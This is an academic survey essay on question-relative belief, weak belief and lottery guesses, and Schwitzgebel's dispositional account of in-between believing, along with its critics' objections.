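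Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal point out that Juliet's choice at home strictly depends on whether it was Romeo who called, and that someone else's number might end in 6300. They repair the example by supposing that Juliet knows nobody else's number does.

The principle about action also supports Harmonic Parts. If the month fixes the outcome of a choice, so does the date. Any choice that raises a question therefore also raises every larger question that contains it. So a person's views on the date and the month will guide some of the same choices, which would be impossible if those views conflicted. To get from behaviour back to belief, Hoek adds the Duck Principle, that anyone whose beliefs give them the dispositions of someone who believes a claim also believes that claim.

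This gives Hoek an advantage over Elga and Rayo, whose access tables list separately the occasions on which each piece of information is available. He objects that beliefs would explain little if they were available only on some occasions. Mary's belief that beans will keep her healthy is a good explanation of why she eats them every day only if the belief is reliably active. On Hoek's theory, the payoffs of a choice determine which question it raises, and so which beliefs should guide it.

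### The three-digit prime

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, argue that Hoek's condition on parts of questions brings back omniscience. Their example is again Chip, who believes that his security code is 107. Yalcin's account can leave Chip undecided on "Is the code prime?". Hoek's can't, because every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, which makes "Is the code prime?" part of that question. By Harmonic Parts, Chip must then believe that his code is prime, that it is the 28th prime, and so on for every other mathematical property of 107.

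The prediction about behaviour is just as bad. Suppose a bank teller offers Chip a prize for saying correctly whether his code is prime. The code fixes the payoff of each reply, so this choice raises "What is the code?". If the code is 107, only "yes" wins the prize, so the prediction is that Chip will say "yes" at once. Likewise, a complete answer to "What is in the box?" fixes the number of eggs, so a person who answers it with thirteen cartons of a dozen must believe that there are 156 eggs.

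Hoek's reply that people rarely have views on very large questions works well for some cases. He asks why a Rubik's cube is puzzling when all the information needed to solve it is in plain sight. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A puzzled person plausibly has views about a few coloured squares at a time, much as Hoek knows several routes through a city but has no mental map of the whole. But answering "What is the code?" takes only ten bits, and Chip does so without hesitating. If he has no view on that question, people have far fewer beliefs than we usually suppose.

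Hoek can also answer an objection from Teague, who imagines King William settling the question "Which kinds of war can England avoid?". Nuclear war is a kind of war, so by Harmonic Parts William would have a view about it. Teague himself suggests replying that William's question covered only the kinds of war he had concepts for. That reply doesn't help with Chip, who has the concept of a prime.

Kipper and colleagues consider other replies on Hoek's behalf. Perhaps Chip believes that his code is prime but doesn't believe that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. This is odd if he understands the sentence, and a defender of the classical picture could give the same reply. The reply also fails if Chip wants a prime code for security reasons, since he then cares about the number, not the sentence. Another reply is to add impossible worlds, including some where 107 is not prime. But then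 there would also be impossible worlds where it is 13 March and not March, so "What month is it?" would no longer be part of "What date is it?", and the web would lose such connections between questions.

Hoek also cannot drop the requirement that people believe the parts of what they believe, because it follows from his principle about action together with the Duck Principle. Giving up the Duck Principle would not help, since the prediction about Chip and the teller doesn't depend on it. Hoek makes the same point against the classical picture, which, he says, gets behaviour wrong whatever one calls belief. The objection is strong and seems to require a different definition of parthood. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues similarly that people can intend to solve one problem and not another even though, as partitions, one is part of the other.

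Juliet's case raises a further problem for Hoek. In the phone booth she has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", since she would reject any number that doesn't begin with 212-529. Her reaction to the note shows that she also answers "yes" to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", which is part of that question. By Harmonic Parts, her view on the whole number must include this answer, so she should be able to finish dialling. The same problem arises if we ask only about the last four digits, because that question has the same part. To avoid this, Hoek would have to say that Juliet has no view at all on what those digits are, not even the view that they could be anything. But she is trying to think of them, and Hoek treats posing a question as acquiring a view on it. Jack's failure to name the person in 23-H raises the same problem for Hoek, though Yalcin's looser account can describe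 it.

This objection is easier to answer than the one about Chip. Hoek could keep the rule that people believe the parts of their beliefs and drop its converse, that a view on a whole question must include the person's views on its parts. Kipper and colleagues note that his proof of the converse relies on a doubtful assumption, that a person who picks an option on its own will still pick it when it is bundled with another choice. Without the converse, Hoek's theory can allow for Juliet and Jack. But he also loses his explanation of deduction, which uses the converse to carry Mandy's knowledge of Detroit into her view on the combined question.

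Hoek has no ready answer to the problem of necessary truths. His theory does distinguish "Either emus can fly or they can't" from "Either it is snowing or it isn't", because they answer different questions. But the one-cell question "Is 107 prime?" is part of every question, so on his theory a rational person with a view on anything believes that 107 is prime.

### Circumstances and algorithms

Kipper and colleagues also think that Hoek ties belief too tightly to action. Juliet might be able to recite Romeo's number when asked for it but not dial it, although the question is the same. She might also forget it in a panic, as Chip might forget his code. Hoek could answer the panic cases by saying that beliefs guide action only in normal conditions, just as a match that is disposed to light when struck does so only if there is oxygen. The difference between reciting and dialling is harder to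 explain this way, since neither is abnormal.

Their own proposal makes circumstances part of the theory. As Kipper and colleagues develop it in the paper with the chess example, each statement comes with a set of normal circumstances, and an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, produces a person's choices within a time limit. A person believes the statement if, in all of those circumstances, the algorithm never picks an option that is dominated given the information associated with the statement. (They use a weaker kind of dominance, on which the better option need only be better in some worlds and never worse.)

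This lets them separate beliefs that are true in the same worlds and answer the same question. To believe that his code is among 101, 103, 107 and so on, Chip needs a procedure that quickly returns "yes" when somebody reads him the list. To believe that his code is a three-digit prime, he needs one that quickly returns "yes" when somebody asks him whether it is. He may have the first procedure without the second, perhaps because his only test for primes is too slow. The proposal also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2, so those who believe it is divisible by 6 usually also believe it is divisible by 2. Someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might believe the first without believing the second.

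The proposal is weak because it gives no way to identify the normal circumstances for a given statement. If a theorist can choose them after seeing what a person does, any mixture of successes and failures will fit the proposal. Hoek's definition of the question a choice raises has trouble with Chip, but it can be applied before anyone has acted. Kipper and colleagues reply that people usefully call vases fragile even though the disposition to break also depends on normal conditions. But people broadly agree on the normal conditions for a vase, and it is less clear that they agree on those for remembering a phone number.

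## Can changing the alternatives rationally change the answer?

In most of the cases so far, changing the question exposes a limitation. Jack can't retrieve a name, and Chip hasn't worked out that 107 is prime. But an answer can also change with the question when the person has forgotten nothing and made no mistake in reasoning, most clearly in lottery cases.

Mandelkern describes two fair lotteries, each with 1,000 tickets, of which Susie holds 450. In the two-person lottery, Billie holds the other 550. In the crowded lottery, 550 other people hold one ticket each. For each lottery, Mandelkern asks whether you think Susie will win and who, if anyone, you think will win.

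| Lottery | Question | Credence in each cell | Natural answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person | Will Susie win? | Yes 0.45, no 0.55 | No |
| Two-person | Who will win? | Susie 0.45, Billie 0.55 | Billie |
| Crowded | Will Susie win? | Yes 0.45, no 0.55 | No |
| Crowded | Who will win? | Susie 0.45, 550 others 0.001 each | Susie |

The credence that Susie will win is 0.45 in every row. In the crowded lottery, the person's other credences also stay the same between the two questions, since there are 551 possible winners with the same chances. "Will Susie win?" groups the other 550 into one cell, which is more likely than Susie's. "Who will win?" puts each of them in a separate cell, and Susie's cell is 450 times as likely as any other.

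### Belief as a guess

These answers are a problem for the view that believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 or more, nobody can believe that Susie will win. If it is below 0.45, people in both lotteries believe that she will win and also that she won't.

Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that a confidence threshold can't account for rational belief, even if it varies with the context and the proposition. Suppose an expert tells one bettor that horses A, B and C have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another expert tells a second bettor that the chances are 45%, 50% and 5%. The first bettor can reasonably think that A will win. The second can't, because B is likelier, even though the second bettor is more confident in A than the first is. The question and the horse are the same in both cases, so no single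 threshold could count 40% as enough and 45% as too little.

Holguín concludes that a person thinks whatever follows from their guess about the question at hand, together with what they are sure of. This keeps Yalcin's idea that belief is relative to a question but changes what it means to select a cell. A person who thinks Susie will win the crowded lottery has picked one cell from among those still open, without ruling out the other 550 possible winners.

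The view develops a claim by Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, in *Belief is weak*, that asserting something takes nearly complete confidence, while believing it, in the everyday sense, can take rather little. "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is a fine thing to say. Someone with one ticket in a hundred can think it will lose and still refuse to sell it for a penny. Holguín extends this to very low credences. If A holds 10 tickets out of 1,000 and 990 other people hold one each, "A" is still a reasonable answer to "Who do you think will win?", even with a credence of only 0.01 that A will win.

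"Susie" doesn't seem to be just a polite answer to "Who do you think will win?", which presupposes that you think somebody will. Mandelkern's "if anyone" removes the presupposition, and Holguín points out that people don't always go along with such presuppositions, since they answer "no one" when asked who they are *sure* will win.

Others dispute that belief is weak. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke argues that the linguistic tests used by Hawthorne and colleagues do not show that the ordinary word "believe" is weak. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a problem about beliefs in conditionals, or if-then statements, which the view's defenders may be unable to solve by the method they use elsewhere. Holguín defends a theory of what "thinks" expresses, and he leaves open whether that is the state epistemologists call belief. So even if Clarke is right about "believe", the answers about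 what people think would still need explaining.

### Which guesses the rule allows

A guess can be more or less specific. Suppose five candidates, A to E, have chances of winning of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Someone might guess that A will win, or only that A or B will. Mandelkern uses these candidates to illustrate Holguín's cogency rule, which requires every answer included in a guess to be likelier than every answer left out.

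| Guess | Credence | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Yes |
| A or B | 0.70 | Yes |
| A, B or C | 0.85 | Yes |
| A, B, C or D | 0.95 | Yes |
| Any of the five | 1.00 | Yes (no opinion) |
| B | 0.30 | No, omits A |
| A or C | 0.55 | No, omits B |
| B, C or D | 0.55 | No, omits A |

Five candidates can be combined into 31 guesses, and the rule allows only five of them. "A or C" is more likely to be true than "A" but still fails, so the rule does not simply favour probable guesses. A person who thinks A will win also thinks that A or C will win, but the rule forbids giving "A or C" as the whole answer, as in "no one in particular, but I think it will be A or C".

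Because more than one guess can be permissible, two people with identical credences can think different things. One can say "A" and the other "I have no idea" without either making a mistake. Holguín infers that credences don't determine what a person thinks, and suggests that the person's choice of guess does. He adds that the two would accept the same bets. This limits how much a change of guess can matter. A bet that pays £1 if Susie wins is worth 45p to someone who is 45% confident she will win and cares only about the average return, whichever question they have just answered.

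It also explains how weak belief can break one of Hoek's rules. Suppose there is a 40% chance that James Bond is in London and a 20% chance each that he is in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich. Asked which city he is in, a reasonable person says London. Asked which country, they say Germany, at 60%. But "Which country?" is part of "Which city?", so by Harmonic Parts anyone who answers "London" must also answer "the United Kingdom". Hoek bases the rule on the role of belief in guiding action, and a guess about Bond does not guide action in that way. An agent sent to find him would act on the probabilities instead. The two theories can both be right if they describe different states.

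The best objection to Holguín also comes from the Bond case. No sensible person would say in one breath that they think Bond is in London rather than Frankfurt or Berlin, and in Germany rather than the United Kingdom. If "thinks" is relative to a question, people should be able to hear a sense in which this is true, but they can't. Holguín replies that people miss such shifts even in words that everyone agrees depend on context. Ann can speak Finnish, in that she could learn it, and can speak only English, in that she knows no other language. Yet "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory. He also notes that a theorist who rejects question-relativity must say that one of the separate answers, "London" or "Germany", is a mistake, although both sound fine alone. I find this second reply more persuasive.

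### Feeling likelier with scattered rivals

Mandelkern wonders whether the lottery answers just reflect a mistake about probabilities. The psychologists Windschitl and Wells had already studied similar judgments in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (1998). They gave people stories in which one outcome had a fixed chance, and varied only how the remaining chances were divided. In one story, the reader holds 21 of 88 raffle tickets, and either the five rivals hold 12 to 15 each or one of them holds 52. In another, a girl reaches without looking into a jar with two chocolate-chip cookies and seven others, which are either all different or all oatmeal. In a third, Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms, and either four people share the other 20 or one person cleans them all.

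Some participants rated the outcome on a verbal scale from "impossible" to "certain", and others used a percentage scale. The raffle and cookie studies had 96 people on each scale, and the classroom study had 74. The table gives average ratings, on 11-point scales for the first two stories and 21-point scales for the third.

| Story | Words: rivals scattered | Words: rivals concentrated | Numbers: rivals scattered | Numbers: rivals concentrated |
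|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Cookie jar | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Classrooms | 13.9 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Participants rated the outcome as more likely in words when its rivals were scattered, but the difference in their numerical ratings was small and not statistically significant. Windschitl and Wells conclude that people know the probability but also have a quick, intuitive sense of certainty, which depends mainly on how the outcome compares with its strongest rival. Their evidence that the effect differs between the scales is weaker than their evidence for the effect itself, because a direct test of the difference was significant only for the cookie jar.

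The effect also appeared in people's choices. Windschitl and Wells let 80 people choose a place in one of two real-looking raffles, each with 25 slots and a $20 prize. In one raffle, another entrant held seven slots. The chance of winning was the same in both, but 65% chose the raffle without that entrant. One explained, "I felt I would have a better chance when everyone was even." Choosing that raffle was not irrational, since the odds were equal, but this reason was a mistake about probability.

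So part of the rival reading is right, because participants were rating how likely something was, and that doesn't depend on how the losing tickets are divided. In the raffle story, people with a 24% chance of winning gave an average rating above "as likely as unlikely", the midpoint of the verbal scale. The experiments support the psychological half of Holguín's view, that people compare an outcome with its strongest rival, but they don't show that doing so is rational. The argument for that has to come from the question being asked. The strongest rival is the right comparison for "Who will win?", which asks for a choice among the candidates, but not for "How likely is Susie to win?" Someone who answers the first question with "Susie, though she'll probably lose" has made no error about the odds.

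### Splitting and merging answers

Jovićević's *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (*Synthese*, 2025) gives a formal model that limits how beliefs can change with the question. Suppose somebody draws a marble from an urn that holds 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. The model has a threshold t of at least 1, which measures caution. The first test is whether any single colour is more than t times as probable as every other. If none is, the same test applies to pairs of colours, then to triples, and so on. (Only combinations without gaps are compared, so one that includes blue and red must include green.) The person believes the first answer that passes, along with everything that follows from it.

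With t = 1, the person believes that the marble is blue, since 0.45 exceeds 0.30. Relative to "Is it blue?", they believe that it isn't, since 0.55 exceeds 0.45. With t = 1.5, blue no longer qualifies, because 0.45 does not exceed 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The best pair, blue or green, has a probability of 0.75, which exceeds 1.5 times the 0.45 of the next pair, green or red (0.675). The cautious person therefore believes that the marble is blue or green. Holguín leaves open which of the allowed guesses a person makes, whereas here the threshold determines it.

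Jovićević proves that refining a question, or making it coarser, can overturn a belief. But he also proves that a belief survives if the refinement splits only answers that the person rejects. Suppose someone believes "blue or green" relative to a question whose other answer is "red or yellow". If the question now separates red from yellow, the belief survives, because neither colour can be more probable than "red or yellow". Merging rejected answers can still overturn a belief, because several improbable answers can combine into a probable one.

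This explains the crowded lottery. The favoured answer to "Will Susie win?" is "no", but "Who will win?" splits that answer into 550 pieces, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays favoured. The odds against Susie are 0.55 to 0.45, a ratio of about 1.22, so a person cautious enough to have t = 1.5 has no view on whether she will win, but still names her when asked who will.

The model may also explain Randy's case. Holguín's rule allows "Randy" as the answer to "Who cleaned the room?" however the other classrooms are divided. With t = 2, Randy's 30 rooms are enough against a rival's 7 but not against a rival's 20, so the model supports believing he did it only in the scattered version. The fit with the participants' responses is only suggestive, because they rated a likelihood and did not name a cleaner.

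Jovićević proves that, as on Yalcin's account, a person who believes two things relative to the same question also believes their conjunction. This need not hold when the questions differ. In a lottery with a million tickets, a person can believe of each ticket, relative to the question of whether it will win, that it will lose. They needn't and shouldn't believe that every ticket will lose.

The model has at least one awkward result. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is which flip that will be. Each flip is half as likely as the one before to be the answer, so the model lets a person believe either that it will be the first flip or nothing informative at all. Yet it seems sensible to think the coin will land heads by the third flip, which has a probability of 7/8. Jovićević replies that this belief answers a different question, "Will it land heads by the third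 flip?", and that the model allows it relative to that question.

### Alternatives and wording

On these accounts, what a person thinks depends on their credences, the question and perhaps a level of caution. An answer may therefore change when the alternatives change, but should not change when only the wording does. "Will Susie win?" and "Will Susie lose?" divide the worlds into the same two cells, so someone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. A change of alternatives cannot justify the language model's conflicting answers about the small claims story, or an answer that depends on the order of the options.

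On this prediction, splitting the rejected options should leave the favoured answer in place, while merging them may change the answer. Neither splitting nor merging should affect the probabilities a person states or the bets they will accept.

Wording can change which alternatives a person has in mind, and a theorist who infers the alternatives from the answer can count any answer as rational. A fair test of people or language models therefore has to specify the alternatives beforehand, for instance by listing them. Even then, Holguín's rule allows some variation, since both "Susie" and "I have no idea" are acceptable answers in the crowded lottery. But someone breaks the rule if they name Susie and then, when the same 551 names appear in a different order, pick a holder of a single ticket.

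## What is in-between believing?

Yalcin and Holguín both explain a change in what someone believes by a change in the question. But a person can face the same question twice and feel sure of opposite answers. Someone might leave church certain that there is a God and argue the next day, with equal conviction, that there isn't. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say either that this person believes in God or that they don't.

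Schwitzgebel first argued for in-between believing in 2001 with three examples, which Rowbottom (2007) retells and criticises in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*. In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from Konstantin and fully believed that Konstantin had a certain surname. By the age of eighty, Schwitzgebel will have forgotten him altogether. In the decades between, he will remember the name in some situations and not in others, and it seems odd to suppose that the belief vanishes at a particular moment. Roshini, a schoolteacher, always lists the low prime numbers correctly, without 1, but sometimes gives her class a definition of "prime" that includes 1. She would correct the definition if pressed, though most of the time she would happily agree with it. Antonio feels sure during a church service, or when a child is born, that a divine force guides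 the world. Moore and Botterill (2023) write in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that at other times he views religion as metaphorical and does not defend it in debates.

Partitions of possible worlds are little help here. As with Chip's prime number, they can't separate what Roshini gets right from what she gets wrong. They also can't explain the difference between Antonio in church and Antonio in a debate, because the question is the same in both settings.

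### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, models beliefs on personality traits. People associate being hot-tempered with a cluster of dispositions, such as responding angrily to minor provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and quickly getting frustrated by obstacles. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype, and he thinks being hot-tempered is just matching it. Similarly, on his account, someone believes something if they match the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the respects that matter.

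The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioural dispositions, such as saying so and going to the fridge when one wants a beer. It also includes phenomenal dispositions (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences), such as surprise at finding no beer there, and cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Nobody could list every disposition in a stereotype, but people can tell what belongs in one even for a belief that no one has ever considered, such as that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard.

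Earlier philosophers in this tradition often hoped to translate all talk of the mind into talk of outward behaviour, and so they played down feelings. Schwitzgebel doesn't share that aim. He can therefore answer an objection from Galen Strawson, who imagined "weather watchers" that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them in any way. They still feel surprise and draw conclusions, so they match enough of the stereotype to count as believers. (Belief* is Schwitzgebel's term for having the behavioural and inferential dispositions alone, with consciousness left out of account.)

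On this account, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even a feeling of inner assent is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. A person with every disposition in the stereotype has the belief, and a person with none of them lacks it. For everyone else, ascribing the belief is more apt the more of these dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are.

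How much is enough to count as believing depends on why somebody is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone wondering how the child will do in a quiz on dates can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. Someone who wants to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there should not say this. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best short description of it differs.

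### When a missing disposition doesn't count

Dispositions show themselves only if nothing interferes, or "all else being equal". Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy, has blacked out, or would set off a bomb by speaking. Schwitzgebel excuses such failures, meaning they do not count at all against Joe's having the belief. But it does count against the belief if Joe denies having any beer when he is neither lying nor confused about the question and nothing outside him explains the denial.

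The difference depends partly on how many situations are likely to be affected and how important they are. Once someone defuses the bomb, Joe will again behave like a person who believes that he has beer, whereas an unexplained denial suggests that he will fail to do so in many other situations too. Schwitzgebel gives no rule for weighing these considerations and doubts that there is one. He points out that scientists make good use of generalisations such as "rivers erode the outer bank at a bend" without listing every exception. Some excuses are doubtful. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a type of beer, Schwitzgebel counts him as in between believing and not believing that he has beer.

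Without some limit on excuses, a theorist could defend any claim about what a person believes. The proposal by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal has the same weakness in its appeal to normal circumstances. Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject any excuse that would make the generalisation useless. He can be vaguer than they can because a doubtful excuse yields an in-between case, but his account makes less definite predictions as a result.

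### Twelve dispositions

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a white philosophy professor, also called Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are intellectually equal, but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. The table breaks his description down into twelve dispositions that belong to the stereotype for believing in equality.

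| Disposition | Kind | Does the professor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| To say that the races are equally intelligent | Behavioural | Yes |
| To defend this claim in an argument | Behavioural | Yes |
| To condemn racial discrimination | Behavioural | Yes |
| To feel inner assent when she considers the claim | Phenomenal | Yes |
| To feel shock at openly racist remarks | Phenomenal | Yes |
| To conclude that people who rank races by intelligence are wrong | Cognitive | Yes |
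| To grade Black students' work without bias | Behavioural | No |
| To treat Black students fairly in class discussion | Behavioural | No |
| To be no more surprised by a Black student's excellent essay than by anyone else's | Phenomenal | No |
| To expect as much of Black students on the first day as of others | Cognitive | No |
| To need no extra evidence that a Black job applicant is capable | Cognitive | No |
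| To expect as much wit from a Black cashier as from a white one | Cognitive | No |

The professor has six of the twelve dispositions. Her opposite would argue that some races are less intelligent but grade, hire and chat without any bias. (Schwitzgebel mentions Huckleberry Finn as someone whose reactions are better than his principles.) This person would also have six of the twelve, but none of the same ones. A score of one half would describe both people, but the difference between them would matter to a student choosing between their classes.

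Giving the dispositions different weights doesn't solve the problem with the score. If the first six rows count for nearly everything, the professor scores close to 1, and if the last six do, she scores close to 0. Which weights are right depends on what one wants to know about her. The score also depends on how one divides the list into rows. Splitting "to defend this claim in an argument" into separate rows for lectures, articles and dinner parties would raise her score from 6 out of 12 to 8 out of 14 without any change in her.

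Schwitzgebel concludes that such cases lie on a spectrum with many dimensions. He treats them like other patterns that a person only partly fits. Villia, for example, is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so someone who wants to be accurate will say that rather than simply call her honest or dishonest. A simple answer can still serve a limited purpose. We can say the professor believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but one Black student advising another about whether to take her class can say she doesn't.

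### Why not middling confidence?

The professor asserts without hesitation that the races are equal and argues for it without hedging. Someone who was about 50% confident would hesitate and hedge, so we can't simply describe the professor as having that credence.

Schwitzgebel gives two other examples. Ellen studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Each woman is quite confident of the relevant claim in some situations and quite confident of its opposite in others, rather than having a credence of, say, 0.6 in it.

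Uncertainty is one way to fall short of a stereotype. If Joe isn't sure that he has any beer, he will offer to check before he promises his guest a drink. Schwitzgebel's other examples include self-deception, a driver who can steer into her driveway but can't say how far to turn the wheel, and partial forgetting. Soon after he left Berkeley, he could easily recite his old phone number. Later he needed a prompt, and he expected that in time he would only be able to pick it out from a list. His confidence did not decline smoothly, because with the right prompt he could be certain of the number and without it he might have no idea. Jack, who can confirm where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't name the person in 23-H, also fits this pattern.

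### Rowbottom's objections

Rowbottom does not deny that there could be in-between states, but he thinks each of the three original examples has a more ordinary explanation. A memory of Konstantin's surname might persist but become impossible to retrieve, and the belief could then end at a definite moment. Besides, even when the two students were neighbours, Schwitzgebel could have failed to recall the name while blind drunk. If failing to remember in some contexts makes a belief in-between, then all beliefs are in-between.

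The clause about excuses answers the second point, because drunkenness affects Schwitzgebel's memory only for an evening, whereas in middle age he will fail to recall the name on many ordinary occasions. On the first point, there may be a definite moment of loss, but we can describe what he can and can't recall without finding it.

Rowbottom holds that Roshini simply has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people do. Schwitzgebel can reply that she may be both inconsistent and in between, since he counts Ellen's failure to "put two and two together" as a way of being in between. But Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent too, and he gave up two of them once he put them together. If giving up a belief so easily shows that Roshini only half believed her definition, perhaps Lewis only half believed that the railroad ran north–south. Yet he seems to have believed it outright, which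 makes Roshini's case the weakest of the three.

Rowbottom objects that the description of Antonio relies on his feelings, which may be a poor guide to what he believes. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that people feel almost nothing about what they take most for granted. Ramsey thought that willingness to bet was a better measure of belief. Schwitzgebel can reply that feelings are only part of the stereotype, and we can also suppose that Antonio would bet at different odds in church than elsewhere.

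Rowbottom then suggests that Antonio's credence changes. Perhaps he has different information in mind in church than elsewhere, in which case a credence near 1 in church and near 0 elsewhere may be consistent. Or perhaps only his mood differs, and his credence is unstable. On this suggestion, being in between is just having a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

Schwitzgebel asks what the professor believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else. People don't lose their beliefs when their minds wander, and an account of her shifting reactions seems to leave out her general attitude. She can also show both attitudes at once, for example by undervaluing a Black student's essay on racial equality while accepting its conclusion. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, replies that her credence may change only when something triggers a change,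 such as meeting a Black person, and may otherwise be quite steady. It may also fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice. Or her credence in equality may be low all along, and she may be wrong about what she believes. He claims only that shifts in credence could explain some cases of this kind.

The reply about triggers answers the lawn-mowing objection. But to predict what the professor will do, Rowbottom would need a list of the triggers and the credence that each produces. That list would have to describe her dispositions in as much detail as Schwitzgebel's account does. The suggestion about rapid fluctuation is less helpful, since Rowbottom accepts that such fluctuation would be extremely hard to distinguish from a steady but unusual set of dispositions.

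Schwitzgebel also allows that a person can shift between full and in-between belief. In his example, Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month and realises that he must take another route, but he still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. On this account, all of Ben's dispositions may briefly align when he reads the email, so that he fully believes the bridge is closed before he slips back into an in-between state.

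Rowbottom also objects to the idea of matching a stereotype. Suppose a skater tells himself that the ice is dangerously thin, skates warily and shudders, but neither warns other skaters nor corrects them when they say it is safe. He lacks several of the stereotypical dispositions, yet he may be entirely sure that the ice is thin and simply enjoy watching people fall in. Schwitzgebel can excuse the missing dispositions, because that one nasty desire explains them all. Rowbottom adds that it makes no sense to speak of the proportion of dispositions a person has if the list is endless. This is a fair criticism of Schwitzgebel's wording, but his account doesn't need a proportion, and the professor's case is a good reason not to use one.

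### Are there stereotypes for beliefs?

Moore and Botterill argue that what people do because of a belief depends on everything else they want and think. Socrates, for example, believed that there was enough hemlock in the cup to kill him, and he drank it. They grant that a few beliefs have something like a stereotype, because most people share certain desires and customs. People who think it is raining tend to take an umbrella. But someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may stay in bed or get up, depending on whether they have a train to catch. And the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no regular connection with what most people want. At best, those who hold it will say so when they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are unlike personality traits such as greed, which tend to show in recognisable behaviour, because beliefs supply information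 that people can use for any purpose.

Schwitzgebel has a good reply about Napoleon, because his stereotypes include more than speech and action. People who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena will be surprised to read that he died in Paris, will think the book is wrong, and will conclude that he died on an island. These dispositions require no particular desire, only a little attention. As for the early riser, Schwitzgebel can include conditional dispositions, such as getting up if one has to catch a train at seven, because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states.

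Their argument still exposes a gap in Schwitzgebel's account. People can say what someone who believes that it is 6.30 would do in countless situations they have never thought about, and they seem to work this out from what the belief is about, not from a remembered cluster of dispositions. Schwitzgebel says that a stereotype consists of the dispositions people are apt to associate with a belief, but he doesn't explain how they associate the right ones. His account could be correct about when to ascribe a belief and still need an explanation of this ability from elsewhere.

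Moore and Botterill also explain the in-between cases themselves. They are representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content playing the right causal role. Schwitzgebel says in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that this view commits to too much about how the mind works. Moore and Botterill think Konstantin's name is still in storage but has become hard to access, while Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, each active in different settings. Ben may have failed to access his new belief and fallen back on habit. They object that these differences are lost when the cases are described only as "partly matches the stereotype".

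This complaint is only partly fair. Schwitzgebel does distinguish forgetting from self-deception and from unreflective inconsistency, but by their patterns rather than their causes. Moore and Botterill accept that having a stored representation doesn't settle what a person "really believes", and that the answer may be vague. So the two sides describe many of the cases the same way but disagree about whether the description is enough.

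Schwitzgebel also treats Ben's stored information as knowledge. He says that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, even while he is only in between believing it. On this view, knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and a person may have the capacity to get something right without tending to do so. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, so not everyone will accept this account.

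### What people endorse and how they live

In most of these cases, what a person sincerely says conflicts with what they do, and a philosopher could remove the vagueness by letting one of the two settle what the person believes. Intellectualism, as Marley-Payne defines it in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, gives priority to the connection between belief and speech or conscious judgement, so on this view people whose behaviour conflicts with their words believe what they say. Tamar Gendler, for example, holds that the professor believes in equality but also has a racist "alief", her word for an automatic, habitual response that doesn't change with the evidence.

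Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind divides so neatly. Habits often respond to evidence. After he parks in a new place, he may set off in the right direction without thinking. Considered judgements can resist evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their minds about racial equality if evidence against it emerged. The professor's bias shows in explicit judgements, such as her opinions of particular applicants, as well as in gut reactions. He also rejects the opposite view, held by David Hunter, that people like her believe what their behaviour suggests and are merely "alienated" from that belief. This leaves out what she would conclude on reflection and which side she would take in an argument, and these also affect how she lives.

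Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that when the facts allow more than one way of classifying a case, philosophers should choose the way that best serves their purposes and values. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone. Daniel tips generously and tries to be nice to them, but he comes across as condescending, and he listens more respectfully to people who look well off. The facts about Daniel don't settle whether we should use "believe" for what he endorses or for how he lives.

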